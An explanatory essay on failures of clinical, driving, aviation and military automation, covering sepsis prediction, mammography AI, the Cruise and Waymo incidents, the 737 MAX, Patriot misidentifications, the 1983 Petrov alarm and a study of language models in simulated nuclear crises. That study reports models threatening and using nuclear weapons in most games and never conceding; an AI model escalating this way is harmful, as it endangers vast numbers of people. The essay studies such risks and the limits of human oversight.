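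Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising an alarm in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

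The move to a new setting explains only part of the model's failure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened, so the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. It even used antibiotics as an input. When the Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a doctor had acted, most of the apparent accuracy disappeared.

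The setting also affects how well a model performs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the original model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

The arrival of COVID-19 was a plainer case of distribution shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. But the episode shows how one event can disturb the same model in many hospitals at once, when staff have the least time to deal with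 it.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems.

| | Original model | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
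| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site, but it still wrongly flagged roughly three to seven patients for each one it flagged correctly. The score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could get very different results. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

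None of this shows that the alarms killed anyone. A missed alert leaves a patient with the care that staff would have given anyway, unless staff have come to rely on the software or ignore it. Alarms may help on balance. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower where hospitals had introduced alert systems. Not all of these systems used AI, and other improvements in care could explain part of the difference.

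### Trials of clinical AI

The best evidence that clinical AI can help comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with a learned model. The model determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them detect cancers. It classified images and did not search for actions to take.

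Radiologists using the model detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with the model. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial's results suggest that an increase of more than 18% is unlikely. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* cites earlier results in which the model cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

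Two radiologists following the usual process therefore missed about a quarter of the cancers. A hospital that refused the software for fear of its errors would leave more of the radiologists' errors uncorrected. The software also had little authority, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

Not every use of AI in medicine has this benefit. A primary care trial in Kenya found that AI advice to clinicians brought no benefit over standard care (Pkhakadze, 2026, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care*).

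Medical AI seems more likely to cause a large death toll through a modest bias in a product that hundreds of hospitals share than through a sudden, bizarre error. Such an error would usually harm one patient, and a nurse or doctor might catch it. Deaths caused by a modest bias would look like ordinary deaths, so hospitals can find the bias only by comparing results across many patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

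### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, which hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out what had gone wrong. Fortune (2024) and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describe the sequence:

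1. The taxi ran over the woman and stopped.
2. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which it began to pull over instead of staying where it was.
3. The software also had the car's position wrong, so it did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.
4. The taxi drove about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour with the woman trapped underneath.

The sensors worked, and one camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better, according to Fox Business.

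Like most driverless cars, the taxi combined learned models that interpret the sensors' data with planning software that searches for a suitable path. It was both a learned system and an optimiser, but the search played little part in the harm. The learned models interpreted the situation wrongly, and the planner, working properly, then carried out the wrong manoeuvre. Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, which is presumably why Cruise's engineers chose it, but they had not allowed for a person under the car.

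People at Cruise then made matters worse by at first telling some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. According to Cruise's statement, California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the next month to change how they responded to collisions, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024.

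### Driverless cars and human drivers

A human driver caused the first impact that day, and driverless cars should be compared with human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, a sister company of Google, published a study of 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

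That is strong evidence about injuries, though it comes from Waymo itself and covers only the cities where the company had chosen to operate. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would probably have had at most one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human one.

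Waymo's shared software has repeatedly caused the same mistake in many cars. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because some had driven into gates and chains across the road, and in December it recalled about 3,000 because some had passed school buses that had stopped for children. Each recall was a software update. Shared software also lets a company correct every car within days, which is not possible with human drivers.

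A fault shared by many self-driving cars does not usually cause many crashes at once, because the cars meet the situation that triggers it at different times, but it would if one event affected them all. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars could cross a dark junction on their own but sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm, and the staff fell behind because so many requests arrived together. Remote confirmation is a good safeguard against rare, separate problems, but a problem that affects many cars at once can overwhelm the staff.

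Suppose driverless cars did all the driving in the United States and cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 8,000. If a faulty update then killed 5,000 people in one morning, that would be a catastrophe, even though the year's total would still be far below today's. Even good evidence about average safety therefore does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Car companies can make this kind of failure much less likely by releasing each update to a few cars first.

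### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an analogy for AI accidents but did not involve AI. The control system at fault, MCAS, followed hand-written rules and used no learned model or search. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On 29 October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off the same system on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

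All five conditions were present in the 737 MAX crashes. MCAS could move the tail without anyone's approval, and a crash is irreversible. It repeated its command for as long as the false reading lasted. Every 737 MAX had the same software, and the pilots had only minutes to work out what was happening. Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual, so before the first crash most of them did not know it existed.

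The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. Pilots' ability to prevent a crash depended on recognising the problem quickly, and Boeing had made that much harder by not telling them about the system.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each high reading, and never push harder than the pilots could pull. These changes did not require more reliable sensors.

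Each crash killed far more than the 50 people in California's definition of catastrophic risk, so a system can cause a disaster of that size without learning or optimising. Boeing's system also compares badly with the older design, because MCAS existed largely to make the new aircraft handle like the previous 737, which had flown without it for two decades. But flying has become far safer as automation has spread, so the crashes are not an argument against automatic control in general.

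### Patriot missiles and the alarm of 1983

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew, and on 2 April another destroyed an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot's software classified objects by rules engineers had written, so it was neither a learned model nor an optimiser in the sense used here.

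In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, because its flight path fitted the broad rules for one. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had no link to the wider network that might have corrected the mistake. The crew had about a minute to decide, British investigators found, and approved the shot.

A 2005 review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board pointed to the number of chances for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the main phase of the war, while the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. With about 60 batteries tracking aircraft, there were millions of occasions on which one could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. A one-in-a-million chance of error each time would have been enough to cause several mistakes. The review also found that operators had learned to trust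 the software, so their approval added less protection than it seemed to.

The Patriots may have saved many more lives than they took, since the missiles they engaged were heading for coalition troops. People also don't reliably do better without automatic classification. In 1994 two American fighter pilots visually misidentified two American helicopters over northern Iraq as Iraqi and shot them down, killing 26 people. In 1988 the crew of the warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

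On 26 September 1983, twenty years before the Patriot incidents, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glare of rocket engines. This system did not learn or optimise either. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported the warning as a false alarm, because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing.

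It is uncertain how close the world came to nuclear war that night. Petrov's superiors could have reached the same conclusion, and only the Soviet leadership could order a launch. But unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a separate source of evidence and a reason to doubt the computer. He also had a little more time.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An AI adviser might help an officer in Petrov's position weigh the evidence, or push the officer to respond quickly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players secretly chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. All three are learned models, and they were optimisers only in the loose sense that they looked for moves that would help them win.

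At least one side threatened to use nuclear weapons in every game. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference.

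Payne also built accidents into the simulation. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was a mistake. At least one such accident happened in 86% of games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725 on Payne's scale, where all-out war is 1,000, and an accident raised the choice to 1,000.

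Most of the accidents did not end in all-out war. Those two did because the model had already escalated most of the way, so a random further escalation was enough. This fits the general argument about conditions quite well, since the error was random but deliberate choices had left no margin for it. The simulation provides little evidence of how often such accidents would happen in reality, because Payne set their probability.

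The games also had no human players for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, despite many crises. However, a model may play more recklessly in an obvious game than it would advise in a real crisis, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. The results are a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, even though they are weak evidence of what the models would do.

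### What the United States and China said

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent added in an interview that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The agreement goes further than a November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

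By 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear whether an air-defence battery firing at one aircraft would count as a major action, or what "involved" means. The soldiers who approved the shot at the Tornado had a minute to decide and no independent evidence, while Petrov had both evidence and reasons for doubt. Bessent's wording would allow either arrangement, since humans were involved in both.
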